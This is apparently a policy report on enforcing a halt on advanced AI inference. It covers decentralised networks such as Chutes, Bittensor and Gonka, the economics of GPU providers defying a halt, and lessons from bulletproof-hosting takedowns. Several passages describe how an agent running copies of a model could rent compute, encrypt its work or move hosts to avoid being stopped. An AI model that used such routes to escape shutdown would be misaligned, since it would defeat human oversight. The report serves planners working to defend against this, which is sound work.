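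Once the gateway closed, a host could wipe its machine, install ordinary software and download the same open-weight model. With an eight-chip server and a fast connection, that might take an hour or two. The host would then have to find its own customers, since Chutes' customers deal only with Chutes. Somebody could also build a replacement gateway, though that seems like weeks of work. Most of the code is public, but some of the security checks are not, and the new gateway would need its own signing keys and the hosts' agreement to switch.

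As with a marketplace, a planner should ask Chutes to save its records before announcing anything. The hosts are anonymous, but the validator needs their internet addresses to send them requests, and an address can usually be traced to a data centre.

Customers can also run their own code on Chutes, which matters for stopping copies that an agent is running. According to the instructions for Chutes' software kit, this requires a Bittensor wallet, which anyone can create with a few commands, and a balance of at least $50. A program can use up to eight GPUs. Chutes builds the program's image and can inspect it, but the program may download a model's weights after it starts. Encryption could also keep Chutes from reading what the agent writes. Chutes can still shut the program down once somebody has identified it.

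SayGM, a gateway on another Bittensor subnet, sells access to Claude, GPT and Gemini alongside models that run on Chutes. Like any reseller, it would lose the closed models when their developers switched them off.

### Bittensor's halt in July 2024

Bittensor's core developers have stopped the chain before. At 7:06 pm UTC on 2 July 2024, a thief began emptying users' wallets. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports that the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor, noticed unusual transfers at 7:26. By 7:41 it had put the chain's validators behind a firewall so that no other computer could connect. This halted all transactions, and a public record of the chain showed none for about the next 35 hours.

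A small group halted a supposedly decentralised network in 15 minutes, but it wanted to stop payments, whereas a planner wants to stop inference. Chutes launched in December 2024, after this halt. Its requests travel over the ordinary internet rather than through the chain. In a similar halt today, hosts would stop receiving tokens, but Chutes could probably keep serving customers for as long as hosts were willing to wait for payment.

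The thief got in through a doctored version of Bittensor's official software library that users downloaded in late May. Developers who wanted to enforce a halt could reach many of the same users with a genuine update, since people evidently install software published under the official name.

The foundation still has this kind of control. Bittensor's *Governance* states that three of the foundation's keys authorise all changes to the chain's rules and that there is no on-chain voting. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) says that the computers running the chain pick up new rules automatically, so their owners don't have to install anything.

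A planned replacement would spread the power a little more widely. Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, two members of a three-person committee would have to approve a change within seven days. Up to 32 large validators and subnet owners could then cancel it during a delay of one to two days, or speed it up if 75% of them agreed. A contested halt could therefore take nine days. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported in May that the new system would arrive in the summer, but the plan still listed it as undeployed on 3 August.

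### Covenant AI's departure in April 2026

Covenant AI, a company that ran several of Bittensor's best-known subnets, left the network on 9 April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports his accusation that Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder, had suspended token pay to Covenant's subnets, shut down some of their infrastructure and sold tokens to put pressure on the company.

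Steeves denied suspending the pay and said the token sales came to less than 1% of his holdings, according to crypto.jobs' *Bittensor Co-Founder Addresses Governance Concerns Following Covenant AI Departure* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the wider claim doesn't depend on it, because Bittensor's own documentation confirms that three keys control the chain.

TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement. Subnet tokens trade against TAO, so hosts whose subnet token held its price in TAO lost about 15% of their pay in dollars. This happened although nobody had changed a rule or switched off a machine. A halt order against a large subnet might well have a bigger effect.

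Bittensor's leaders also could not easily cut off the departed owner's pay. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* reports that the owner kept collecting 18% of the subnet's token pay because the rules had no way to replace an owner. The developers added a way to do so, which took effect in July. Holders can now lock up a subnet's tokens to build a score called conviction. If a subnet is over a year old and its total conviction exceeds 10% of its tokens, ownership passes to whoever has the highest score.

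This rule could matter if Chutes obeyed a halt, because its subnet is old enough to change hands. A rival could take over subnet 64 and its token pay, but only slowly. By Arbos's figures, if a single holder locked 15% of the tokens, those tokens would take about 47 days to count as 10%, while tokens the current owner locks count in full at once. The new owner also wouldn't get Chutes' signing keys or customers.

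Large token holders are much easier to find than hosts. Yuma, a subsidiary of the cryptocurrency company DCG, has more than $200 million staked on Bittensor, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*. A government could forbid such a company from supporting a subnet that defied a halt. If the company sold that subnet's tokens, their price would fall, which would immediately reduce the value of hosts' pay. The subnet's share of new TAO would shrink more slowly because it follows an average of past prices.

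### What happened to Chutes when chips got expensive

Chutes lost about two-thirds of its chips between December 2025 and May 2026. TAO Daily's *Jon Durbin Explains Chutes’ Next Phase as the GPU Market Tightens* summarises an account by one of Chutes' main developers. Token rewards had been enough to attract H200s at about $0.77 an hour, until the GPU shortage pushed up rental prices elsewhere and hosts could earn more by renting their chips there.

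Chutes made part of this reduction deliberately. Agar (2026), in *From Volume to Value*, reported in March that the company had ended several money-losing arrangements, including free use of about 10 billion text tokens a day. Over six weeks, revenue fell by a quarter while revenue per GPU rose by 45%, which implies that the number of GPUs in use fell by almost half.

Still, in *Community Announcement* (2026), published in late February, Agar wrote that Chutes was looking for GPUs but that a global shortage limited it. The most likely explanation is that Chutes dropped its least profitable work because hosts had become too expensive to keep. By May it was planning to raise prices and recruit new hosts.

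If hosts leave when their pay falls, cutting their token income would shrink a network within weeks or months, which is much slower than closing the gateway. The chips would then go to whoever paid most. In a halt on one open-weight model, most of them would probably end up doing permitted work, since there is so much more of it. But some of the highest offers could come from people who wanted to use the halted model.

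Token pay could also rise during a halt. If the large clouds closed and Chutes did not, investors might buy its subnet token, expecting its business to boom. The tokens that hosts earn would then be worth more, which would give hosts a reason to add machines even if Chutes did not decide to pay them more. A planner should therefore deal with the gateway before the large clouds shut down, or at the same time.

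### Gonka and volunteer swarms

On Gonka, hosts do the work that Chutes' validator does. Any host can receive a customer's request, run the model on its machines, or check another host's answer. A blockchain records payments and proof of the work. According to Gonka's *FAQ*, hosts regularly run a short test of their computing power, and the results determine their pay and votes.

Hosts must vote to add or remove a model or to upgrade the chain's software. One upgrade, version 0.2.8, removed every model except two from Alibaba's Qwen family. Hosts that kept serving the removed models risked losing their voting weight and the pay that goes with it. When a host switches models, the change takes effect in the next accounting period, which lasts about a day.

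The vote itself might take longer. A sample proposal in the FAQ has a voting period of ten minutes, but the sample appears to come from a test network, so a planner should look up the current period on the chain.

Hosts might well agree to drop one dangerous model, because they could earn the same money by running another. They would have much less reason to vote for a halt on all advanced inference, which would end their income.

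Finding the hosts and ordering them to stop would be cheaper for a government than trying to win the vote by adding its own machines. A new host gets only 20% of its full voting weight unless it puts up Gonka's coin as collateral, and in June hosts could get the coin mainly by earning it. If the existing hosts all had full collateral and voted no, a government without collateral would need more than five times their combined computing power to win.

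Petals, BigScience's volunteer system from 2022, has no token and no voting system. Anyone with a consumer graphics card can join. Volunteers can leave whenever they like, and they are owed no payment that would give them a reason to stay.

| Who acts | Gonka | Volunteer swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway company | None | None |
| Core developers | Can propose an upgrade, which hosts must approve | Can publish an update, which volunteers may ignore |
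| Hosts | Can vote a model out or stop serving it | Can leave at once |
| Token holders | No votes without computing power | No token |
| Exchanges | Little effect while the coin is unlisted | No effect |
| Data centres | Can cut off their own tenants in minutes | Little effect on machines in homes |

New Gonka hosts find the network through public entry points. The FAQ lists ten, four of them under Gonka's web address. Closing all ten would make it harder to join, but hosts already connected to each other would keep operating.

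Gonka's blockchain cannot add blocks if computers with a third or more of the voting weight go offline. If a few large hosts had that much, their data centres could stop all payments and votes within minutes by disconnecting them. The remaining hosts would still have their machines and models, and they could start a new chain because the code is public.

The chain doesn't reliably identify the large hosts. It verifies each host's total computing power but not the hardware that supplies it, and many hosts run several servers under a single entry. A planner could estimate a host's size from its voting weight, but would need the data centre's help to count its servers.

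A volunteer swarm is easier to break but also easier to rebuild. A model can't run without all its layers, so a planner could stop the swarm by removing only the machines that hold one layer. The swarm could restart once another member loaded that layer. Even a complete swarm would probably run a frontier-scale model slowly.

A private group is harder to notice. *FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised* (Belshaw and Watson, 2026) describes a small group that planned in July to share AI work through co/core, a cooperative network that keeps a public record of completed jobs. By September the group had switched to SwarmLLM, which runs one model across computers the group already uses, so nobody outside the group would need to take part. But 30 ordinary laptops with 16 GB of memory each couldn't hold Kimi K2.6, so a planner can leave groups like this alone unless the dangerous model is much smaller.

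### The federation plan

The people who build these networks think too few companies control AI. In an October post, Chutes argued that a handful of firms own the leading models, the data and the hardware, and are seeking regulation that would protect their position. Gonka describes itself as a network run by its own hosts, which reduces dependence on centralised cloud companies. Belshaw and Watson ask whether people could share AI with each other instead of subscribing to a distant service. Many of them would see a government's power to halt AI as one more way for a few people to decide what everyone else may use.

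Chutes plans to make itself harder to stop. In August 2026, *Last Week in Chutes* (Khan, 2026) described a federation in which Chutes would be one of several companies selling access to the same GPUs. These companies might be in the United States, Britain and Singapore, each following local law. Companies that locked up tokens would receive a share of the network's capacity, which they could lend to each other. If one country banned a model, the company there would stop serving it and pass its share to a company somewhere the model was still legal, so the network would keep running.

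This would defeat a halt order sent only to the company selling the service. Suppose the United States banned an open-weight model and the American company obeyed. The company in Singapore could take over the capacity and keep the model running, perhaps on machines in Texas. An American halt law would therefore have to cover the owners of machines in the United States as well as companies that sell access to models. The federation could do little to get around an order to the Texas data centre or a halt that all three countries had joined.

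Some of the parts already exist. Chutes has the enclaves and the encryption, and Bittensor has used conviction scores since July, though only to decide who owns a subnet. Bittensor has also described prepaid credits that let a named spender use a service up to a daily limit, and these might be adapted for lending capacity. But Khan's post doesn't name a second company or explain how locked tokens would turn into a share of the GPUs.

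For now, an order to Chutes would probably stop the service on every host, wherever the machines were. A company in Singapore couldn't take over while the enclaves accept only images signed by Chutes and need its passphrase to start. If a second company could sign images and unlock the hosts' machines, a single order would no longer be enough, so planners should watch for this.

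## Getting small providers to obey a voluntary halt

In a voluntary halt, nobody can order a small provider to stop, so each one has to decide whether it can afford to. Stopping would cost a company with 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips about $116,500 a day at a rent of $5 per chip-hour. If its competitors stopped first, their customers would bid up the rent on the chips still running, and stopping would cost it more. Most small providers might stop for a week out of goodwill, but a longer halt would probably need compensation and then a binding order.

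### What 1,000 chips earn and what they cost

The rent of $5 per chip per hour comes from *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026), in which a director at the technology reseller World Wide Technology gives 1,000 B300s as an example of a one-year deal. At that price, renting out the 1,000 chips brings in $120,000 a day.

The costs have to be estimated from other companies' deals. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 of the closely related GB300 chips, so 1,000 chips need about 2.1 megawatts. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that the servers for one company's recent project cost $29 million per megawatt. At that rate, servers for 1,000 chips would cost about $60 million. The company behind that project pays 9% interest where its customers have weaker credit. A provider that borrowed the full $60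 million at 9% and repaid it over five years would owe about $41,000 a day.

Data-centre space costs $90 to $157 a month per kilowatt of computing equipment in two leases that Measured AI describes. The table uses the higher figure. It also assumes electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 40% extra for cooling, and leaves out staff and taxes.

| Per day | Running | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Income from customers | $120,000 | $0 |
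| Loan payments | −$41,000 | −$41,000 |
| Data-centre rent | −$11,000 | −$11,000 |
| Electricity | −$3,500 | $0 |
| Left over | $64,500 | −$52,000 |

The provider owes the loan payments and rent either way, so they don't affect the $116,500 difference between the two columns, but they do determine how long it can afford to halt. With $1 million in the bank, it would run out of money after 19 days. Many neoclouds have little cash to spare. Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*, reports that analysts found they spend far more cash than they generate and that their net debt has risen sharply this year.

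This calculation applies to a halt on all advanced inference. A halt on one open-weight model might cost the provider only a day's income while it switches to another. Deleting copies that an agent is running costs the provider even less, unless the agent is a paying customer. When a developer halts its own closed model, the small provider usually has no decision to make.

### When defying the halt pays

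Defying a halt is profitable if the income from continuing to run exceeds the chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. Suppose customers avoid a provider they catch, and it has to rent out its chips for 25% less than $5 for the next year. It would lose about $11 million. The table shows how likely detection must be to make 30 days of defiance unprofitable.

| Rent during the halt | Income per day | Gain from running for 30 days | Chance of being caught that cancels the gain |
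|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $120,000 | $3.5 million | 32% |
| $10 | $240,000 | $7.1 million | 65% |
| $15 | $360,000 | $10.7 million | 98% |

For a one-week halt, the three percentages fall to 7%, 15% and 23%. A short halt is therefore much easier to maintain, even if rents triple. The $11 million is a guess, though, and could be far too high in a shortage. In June, a Nebius executive told Haranas and Martin that four or five customers were already waiting for each new cluster, so a provider could soon have replaced a customer it lost.

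A provider also gains from higher rents only on chips it is free to rent out again. Most rentals are on contracts of at least six months, according to SemiAnalysis, and a tenant with a fixed price keeps paying that price. Some chips under contract can still go to a higher bidder. Nvidia has promised to rent capacity from AI clouds if they need a customer, with $36 billion of such commitments in July. Nvidia told investors that the clouds can stop supplying it and sell to others at better rates, according to a statement quoted by Cape Fear Advisors.

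### How far rents have already risen

GPU rental prices can double even without a halt. Tunguz (2026) reported that the B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour on one price index in six weeks in spring 2026. The older H100 rose more slowly. According to Measured AI, SemiAnalysis's index of one-year H100 contracts fell from about $1.95 in May 2025 to $1.70 in October, then rose to $2.65 by May 2026.

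The $5 rent for a B300 is out of date. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $10.85 on 28 November, when the H100 rented for $2.95. The two B300 figures come from different kinds of source, so the true rise may be smaller. *直击英伟达财报电话会* (王 and 谭, 2026) reports that Nvidia's finance chief said in November that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip's launch. He or she also said that some customers were renewing leases on older chips at up to twice the original price.

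Prices have risen most for short rentals. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that B200 prices rose between May and November by 28% for immediate rental, 22% for one-year contracts and 14% for two-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors found that customers who commit for three to six months pay about $40 million a year per megawatt, while those who commit for five years pay $9.7 million to $18.7 million. At 480 chips per megawatt, that is about $9.50 per chip-hour against $2.30 to $4.45. 龙's *AI云两强”CoreWeave和Nebius业绩强劲！算力租赁价格大涨，短期合同溢价显著* reports that at Nebius's first auction of computing capacity, its Blackwell chips sold for 15% more than the company had ever charged. Someone trying to replace halted capacity would face these higher short-term prices.

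### Why each provider that stops tempts the next

A voluntary halt has the same problem as a cartel. Cartel members agree to produce less so that the price rises, and the higher price gives each member a reason to exceed its quota. A halt isn't meant to raise prices, but it also reduces supply by taking chips off the market.

The size of the effect depends on how customers respond to price. SemiAnalysis describes demand as "relatively inelastic", meaning that customers cut back little when prices rise. Suppose a 1% price rise reduces the computing they want by half a percent. The new price is then the old one multiplied by

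(*D* / *S*)²

where *D* is the share of demand that remains at the old price and *S* the share of supply.

If the hyperscalers stopped, about 29% of supply would remain. Demand would also fall sharply, because the hyperscalers use many of their own chips and some customers would respect the halt. If half of the demand remained, rents would roughly triple. If small providers with another 5% of the world's chips also stopped, rents would reach 4.3 times their level before the halt, and after a further 5%, almost seven times. The last provider to decide would therefore be much more tempted to keep renting out chips than the first.

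The formula treats all chips as if they were up for rent, so it probably overstates the rise in rents in the first weeks, when most chips are under contract. In the formula, rents would not change if demand fell by 71% along with supply, so persuading customers not to buy may matter as much as persuading providers not to sell.

A voluntary halt is harder to maintain than a cartel for two reasons. An oil producer that cuts its output by a tenth can sell the rest at a higher price, whereas a provider that halts has nothing left to sell. A cartel can also punish members who cheat by flooding the market, as Saudi Arabia did in 1985 and 1986, when oil fell from nearly $30 a barrel to around $10. The hyperscalers could lower rental prices the same way only by switching their machines back on, which would break the halt.

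### Who could make defiance expensive

Large customers have the most direct influence. Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal* describes a five-year contract worth about $288,000 a day to one neocloud. A customer that size could make obeying halts a condition of its next contract, though it may not be able to leave its current one. Microsoft's standard purchase terms let it cancel without cause, but Cape Fear Advisors found that Microsoft's contract with the neocloud IREN excludes that clause.

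Nvidia could put defectors at the back of the queue for new chips. According to 王 and 谭, it already checks before shipping that a customer's site is ready and the money is in place, and it asks some buyers with weaker credit whether anyone has agreed to rent the finished capacity. In November it also told manufacturers to hold server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, according to EconoTimes. A neocloud that plans to double in size next year would take the threat of delay seriously, but it would matter little to a company that has all the chips it wants or buys them second-hand.

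Insurers could refuse to cover losses from work that defies a halt. Lenders usually require borrowers to insure their equipment, so losing cover altogether could put a provider in breach of its loan. But insurers normally change their terms only at annual renewal, which is too slow unless the policy already contains the exclusion.

Reputation matters most to companies that need something from the public soon. Gibson reports that Lambda and Nscale are preparing to sell shares to the public, and they would not want to explain to investors why they ignored a halt. A little-known provider with 1,000 chips has less reason to worry about its reputation.

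Providers may also stop because they fear the danger. In 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and for about seven months nobody is known to have broken the pause. But few laboratories could do such experiments, and none lost $116,500 a day by pausing, as the owner of 1,000 B300s would. That owner could also reason that 1,000 B300s are about 0.01% of the world's computing power, so stopping them would hardly reduce the risk. This argument is weaker if the danger is one copy of a model that an agent is running, because the copy might be on the owner's servers.

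### Cotton farmers and bitcoin miners

American cotton growing in the 1930s is a test case involving many small firms. In August 1931, as prices collapsed, a federal government board asked the cotton states to have farmers plough up every third row without pay. The governors refused. Louisiana then banned cotton planting for 1932, on condition that states growing three-quarters of the country's cotton did the same. Texas would not, so the ban never took effect.

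In 1933 the federal government offered to pay cotton farmers to plough up part of their crop. Farmers signed about a million contracts and ploughed up roughly 10 million acres, a quarter of the crop. The country had nearly two million cotton farms, so about half took part, or somewhat more, since one contract could cover several tenants. Yet the harvest was about as large as the year before, because the remaining land yielded more. In 1934 Congress added a heavy tax on cotton grown above a quota. Payment worked far better than an appeal, but about half the farms still stayed out, even though farmers had to give up only part of their crop, which is easier than stopping altogether.

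Bitcoin miners in Texas are more like neoclouds, and some have since begun leasing sites to them. During a heatwave in July 2022, the state's grid operator asked everyone to save power. According to the miners' trade association, they switched off more than 1,000 megawatts, nearly all of the state's industrial-scale mining. The figure excludes small miners. Stopping can pay well in Texas, because miners can sell back power they have already bought and collect fees for being ready to switch off. In August 2023, the mining company Riot earned $31.7 million this way, while the bitcoin it mined that month was worth about $9 million. The miners' record is therefore better evidence that companies will stop when compensated than that they will stop out of goodwill.

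### Comparing the remedies

The table applies each remedy to the provider with 1,000 B300s.

| Remedy | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Paying its fixed costs | $52,000 a day keeps it solvent | Running still earns $64,500 a day more |
| Paying its lost income | $116,500 a day makes stopping free at the old rent | Falls $120,000 a day short if rents double |
| Suspending loan payments | Cuts its daily loss from $52,000 to $11,000 | Does nothing for a provider without debts |
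| Legal immunity | Protects it from lawsuits for stopping | Brings in no money |
| Penalties | At a 50% chance of being caught, $14.2 million cancels the gain from 30 days at double rent | Needs a law, and the provider may be unable to pay |
| Binding order | Gives it a defence against customers' claims and removes law-abiding demand | Needs a legal power that governments mostly lack |

Legal immunity should come first, because competitors who agree to withhold their product risk breaking competition law, and good intentions may not excuse them. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A government can protect participants from liability, as the United States did in 2020 for companies that coordinated supplies of medical equipment.

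Suspending loan payments costs the public nothing at first, and a provider with $1 million in the bank could go 91 days before running out of money instead of 19. The suspension should apply only to providers that stop, or it would help those that defy the halt just as much.

Compensation works better if the payer holds part of it back. If the provider received half of its $116,500 a day immediately and the rest when the halt ended, it would lose almost $1.2 million by restarting on day 20. It could earn that back in about five days at double rent, so the loss might deter it near the end of a halt but not if the halt had months to run. Louisiana's approach could help at the start. Each provider would promise to stop only if others with, say, 80% of the small providers' chips made the same promise, so none would have to stop alone.

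A binding order can also cover customers, if the government writes it that way, and so reduce the demand that drives up rents. Payments can't do that, but they complement an order because they can begin on the first day, while the government prepares it.

### What a week of compensation would cost

At the end of 2025, owners other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI, Tesla and the Chinese companies held about 3.3 million H100-equivalents. If their share of the world total stayed the same, they had about 5.1 million by mid-2026. The cost of paying these owners to idle all their chips for a week depends on what the payment covers.

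| Basis of payment | Cost for one week |
|---|---|
| Loan payments and data-centre rent, as in the example | $0.8 billion |
| The H100's rent in mid-October, $2.74 an hour | $2.3 billion |
| The B300's rent in late November, adjusted for its greater power | $4 billion |

The middle figure uses the price of actual rentals reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Using the typical advertised price of $3.53 an hour would raise the cost to $3 billion.

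Measured AI estimates that all neoclouds together, including CoreWeave, were taking in about $12 billion a quarter in mid-2026, or $0.9 billion a week. The $2.3 billion is much higher because many of the 5.1 million belong to companies that use the chips themselves or haven't installed them yet, and because older contracts have lower rents. Paying providers what their customers paid them in the month before the halt would therefore cost less than $1 billion a week. Basing payments on that month would also stop people from plugging in unused chips to collect the money. Companies that use their own chips have no customer payments to go by and would need a separate scheme.

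Compensation would cost little if the halt covered only one open-weight model. If 1% of these chips were running it and each lost a day's income at $2.74 an hour, the total would be about $3.4 million. A government could pay that within days, and it would be worth paying even if half the recipients would have stopped anyway.

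## Preparing for operators that move or reopen

Some providers would refuse to stop even for compensation, and a few might pretend to close and then reopen under another name. The best evidence about such providers comes from action against bulletproof hosts, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints. Sanctions alone have barely interrupted these companies. Disconnecting one from the internet reduced spam worldwide for about four months. The closures that lasted longest combined arrests with seizing machines. AI servers are much harder to replace than the ones criminals rent, but most AI hosting is lawful, so a halt planner would get less help shutting it down.

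### How authorities close a bulletproof host

*FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) describes a typical example, Virtualine, which advertised on crime forums, traded under at least five other names and boasted about the complaints it ignored. According to *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026), almost a fifth of the illicit money that researchers traced to bulletproof hosts this year went to Virtualine. The FBI took over its web address in October.

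Losing a web address does a host little harm, because it can buy another. In December 2018, the FBI seized the addresses of 15 websites that sold attacks meant to knock other sites offline. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of the sites was attracting visitors again three days later, at an address registered in June and left unused. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied two later rounds of seizures, in December 2022 and May 2023. Some operators gave up, but many erased their logs, bought new addresses and extended customers' subscriptions to make up for the lost time. Operators set up new addresses faster after the second round, presumably because they had prepared.

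Other measures do more damage. A host's upstream providers, the larger networks that connect it to the internet, can disconnect it. Police can seize its servers. Sanctions freeze a host's assets in the countries that impose them and forbid people there to do business with it.

A data centre could also cut power to its tenants during a halt, which would be quick but not very selective. CNews' *Европа нанесла удар по российским хостинг-провайдерам и VPN* (2026) reports that the owners of a European data centre, nLighten, cut power without warning on 2 June 2026, hitting several Russian hosting companies and VPN services at once.

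### McColo, 2008

McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, housed the controllers of six large botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that send spam on command. Virus Bulletin's *Disconnection of dubious provider sees spam levels plummet* (2008) attributes more than 75% of the world's spam to these botnets. The journalist Brian Krebs spent several months collecting evidence about McColo and then contacted its two main upstream providers. The providers disconnected McColo on 11 November 2008, within days of hearing from him.

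Estimates of how much the McColo shutdown reduced spam vary widely. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of addresses known to send spam, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%, while others reported falls from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low figures came from places that counted spam only after its lists had blocked most of it. If so, the amount that reached people's inboxes changed much less than the total. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* raises the same doubt, although it found a sharp fall in spam arriving at a British internet provider.

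The bots were still intact. *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover* (Hines, 2008) reports that the security firm FireEye saw over 450,000 of them still trying to reach their missing controllers. On the weekend of 15 November, McColo got back online through another network, Telia, and the bots started sending spam again. Telia cancelled the connection within hours, but reports at the time said somebody had already used it to copy a lot of data to Russia.

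FireEye also worked out which web addresses the bots of one botnet, Srizbi, would try next, and registered them first. FireEye stopped after about two weeks because of the cost. Srizbi's operators then registered some of the addresses and regained control of their bots from a server in Estonia. By 25 November, spam had doubled in a week, according to *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown* (Prince, 2008). *Spam levels recover* (Virus Bulletin, 2009) reports that spam took four months to return to its old level.

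The gateway of a token-paid network such as Chutes resembles McColo. If the gateway reopened, the network's idle hosts could resume work within minutes, so a planner would have to keep it closed while finding the hosts.

### Stark Industries, 2025 and 2026

Stark Industries Solutions appeared two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and became a base for attacks on European websites. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* reconstructs what the company did before and after the EU sanctioned it. The last two dates in the table come from *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* by ELLIO, a security firm that runs decoy computers to record attacks.

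| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April 2025 | Stark moves most of its Russian address ranges to UFO Hosting, a new company in Moscow |
| 8 May | The press reports, from a leaked document, that the EU plans sanctions on Stark's founders |
| 16 May | Stark's main network passes to a newly registered Moldovan entity, PQ Hosting Plus |
| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and its two founders |
| 29 May | The business reopens as THE.Hosting, under a Dutch company called WorkTitans |
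| 5 August | ELLIO first detects hostile scanning from THE.Hosting's new network |
| 18 May 2026 | Dutch investigators raid WorkTitans and its internet supplier |

Recorded Future judges that the sanctions were "largely ineffective" and caused no lasting disruption. Stark had 12 days' warning from the leak, and the April transfers suggest that it expected trouble even earlier. The EU also didn't sanction Stark's parent company, PQ.Hosting, though it mentioned the company in the sanctions. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) points out that the sanctions also missed MIRhosting, a Dutch company that provided one of Stark's two main connections to the internet.

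Several security firms documented the business's move as it happened, according to webhosting.today (2026). But almost a year passed between the sanctions and the raid, and the new network was busiest in November and December 2025, when ELLIO recorded over two million scanning sessions a month.

In the raid, investigators arrested the two men behind WorkTitans and MIRhosting and seized more than 800 servers. THE.Hosting's customers were told in a message that their data was gone for good (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). MIRhosting's founder, Andrey Nesterenko, denies evading sanctions and says the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions appeared. Dutch investigators say much of the infrastructure moved shortly after the sanctions appeared, according to a summary by the law firm Willkie (2026). Records show that address transfers to WorkTitans began on 29 May, which supports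 the investigators' account, but the machines could have changed hands earlier.

The scanning continued after the raid, with ELLIO counting about 20 attacking addresses that day, 28 the next day and 32 the day after. Eight days after the raid, about a third of the address ranges ELLIO had recently seen in use were offline and none of them had reappeared on another network, but THE.Hosting still had 484 ranges online. A few dozen addresses could belong to a handful of customers, so these counts show that the network survived but not how much of the business did. A planner who seized 800 AI servers would need to know how many the operator had left.

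### Aeza and Media Land

The United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian hosting provider, on 1 July 2025, along with its British branch, two other subsidiaries and four people (The Hacker News, 2025). After the announcement, the security firm Silent Push saw Aeza's IP addresses moving to another network. Gridinsoft's *Media Land Sanctioned* names Aeza's new companies in Britain, Serbia and Uzbekistan. The United States and Britain sanctioned the British company, Hypercore, on 19 November, 141 days after the first sanctions.

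Aeza's leaders could easily keep their European connections because the EU had not joined the sanctions. VSquare quotes Qurium, a Swedish non-profit, which complains that such infrastructure passes to new companies "within days" whenever the US Treasury acts. Qurium also blames the German network aurologic for keeping hosts like Aeza online. In October 2026, SecurityLab's *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* reported that investigators had found Aeza's infrastructure under new names. It had grown from 6,400 addresses to 137,000 in four years. Addresses are a rough measure of size, since one server can use many, but growth this large suggests that the business is not in decline.

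The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, another Russian host, in November 2025. Britain's National Crime Agency predicted in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) that the sanctions would make it harder for criminals to plan and launch attacks. There is little public evidence of their effect. The sanctions also named individuals, including the general director and the man who allegedly collected customers' payments, according to The Record. American prosecutors unsealed charges against three of Media Land's leaders in July 2026. Сизов (2026), in *США звинувачують російських «куленепробивних» веб-хостерів у кібератаках*, considers arrests unlikely because all three live in St Petersburg.

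### What made some closures last

| Host and action | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| McColo, disconnected by its upstream providers | A few days at most | Spam rose again after two weeks and recovered in four months |
| Stark, EU sanctions | 12 days or more | The business carried on and had a new name after nine days |
| Aeza, US sanctions | Unclear | Infrastructure moved within days |
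| WorkTitans, arrests and 800 servers seized | None known | Scanning continued, but the network shrank |

The most complete closure was probably CyberBunker's, a host in a former NATO bunker in western Germany. In September 2019, after a years-long investigation, several hundred police officers raided the site and took its servers. The references in *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021) record that prosecutors charged eight suspects in 2020. A court convicted them the following year. The business does not seem to have reopened. Its machines and operators were in one building, in a country whose authorities wanted to prosecute the operators, which was true of neither Stark nor Aeza.

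There are too few cases to separate the effect of arrests from the effect of seizing equipment. Sanctions imposed alone were more clearly weak, because they relied on other companies refusing to deal with a named business, and the business could easily change its name. Authorities can combine these tools if they plan together. In February 2025, for example, Dutch police seized 127 servers from the host Zservers within days of American, British and Australian sanctions against it.

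McColo's upstream providers achieved more in a day than sanctions against Stark did in a year, without arresting anyone or seizing equipment. They acted at almost the same time, and the botnets' operators had no replacement controllers ready. Telia's brief reconnection of McColo shows how much depended on every network refusing to connect it.

### Where AI hosting differs

Seizing equipment should work better against an AI host than an ordinary one, because AI servers are harder to replace. Based on the earlier estimate for 1,000 B300 chips, one eight-chip server costs about $480,000 and needs 17 kilowatts. Replacing 800 of them would cost about $384 million and require a site with more than 13 megawatts available. Ordinary servers cost a few thousand dollars each, and a host can rent more the same afternoon. AI chips are also scarce, so even an operator with the money might wait months for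 new ones.

An operator can still change its company's name and internet addresses, as Stark did, but moving hundreds of AI servers takes lorries and another building with enough electricity. So a planner who tracks the machines by serial number and location would be much harder to fool than one who tracks companies. This is a large advantage if the aim is to stop all advanced inference.

The advantage shrinks when the aim is to stop one open-weight model. The operator may lose its servers, but a customer can rent eight H200s elsewhere for about $1,250 a day and start the same model again. Like the botnet operators who left McColo, the customer only needs to find other machines.

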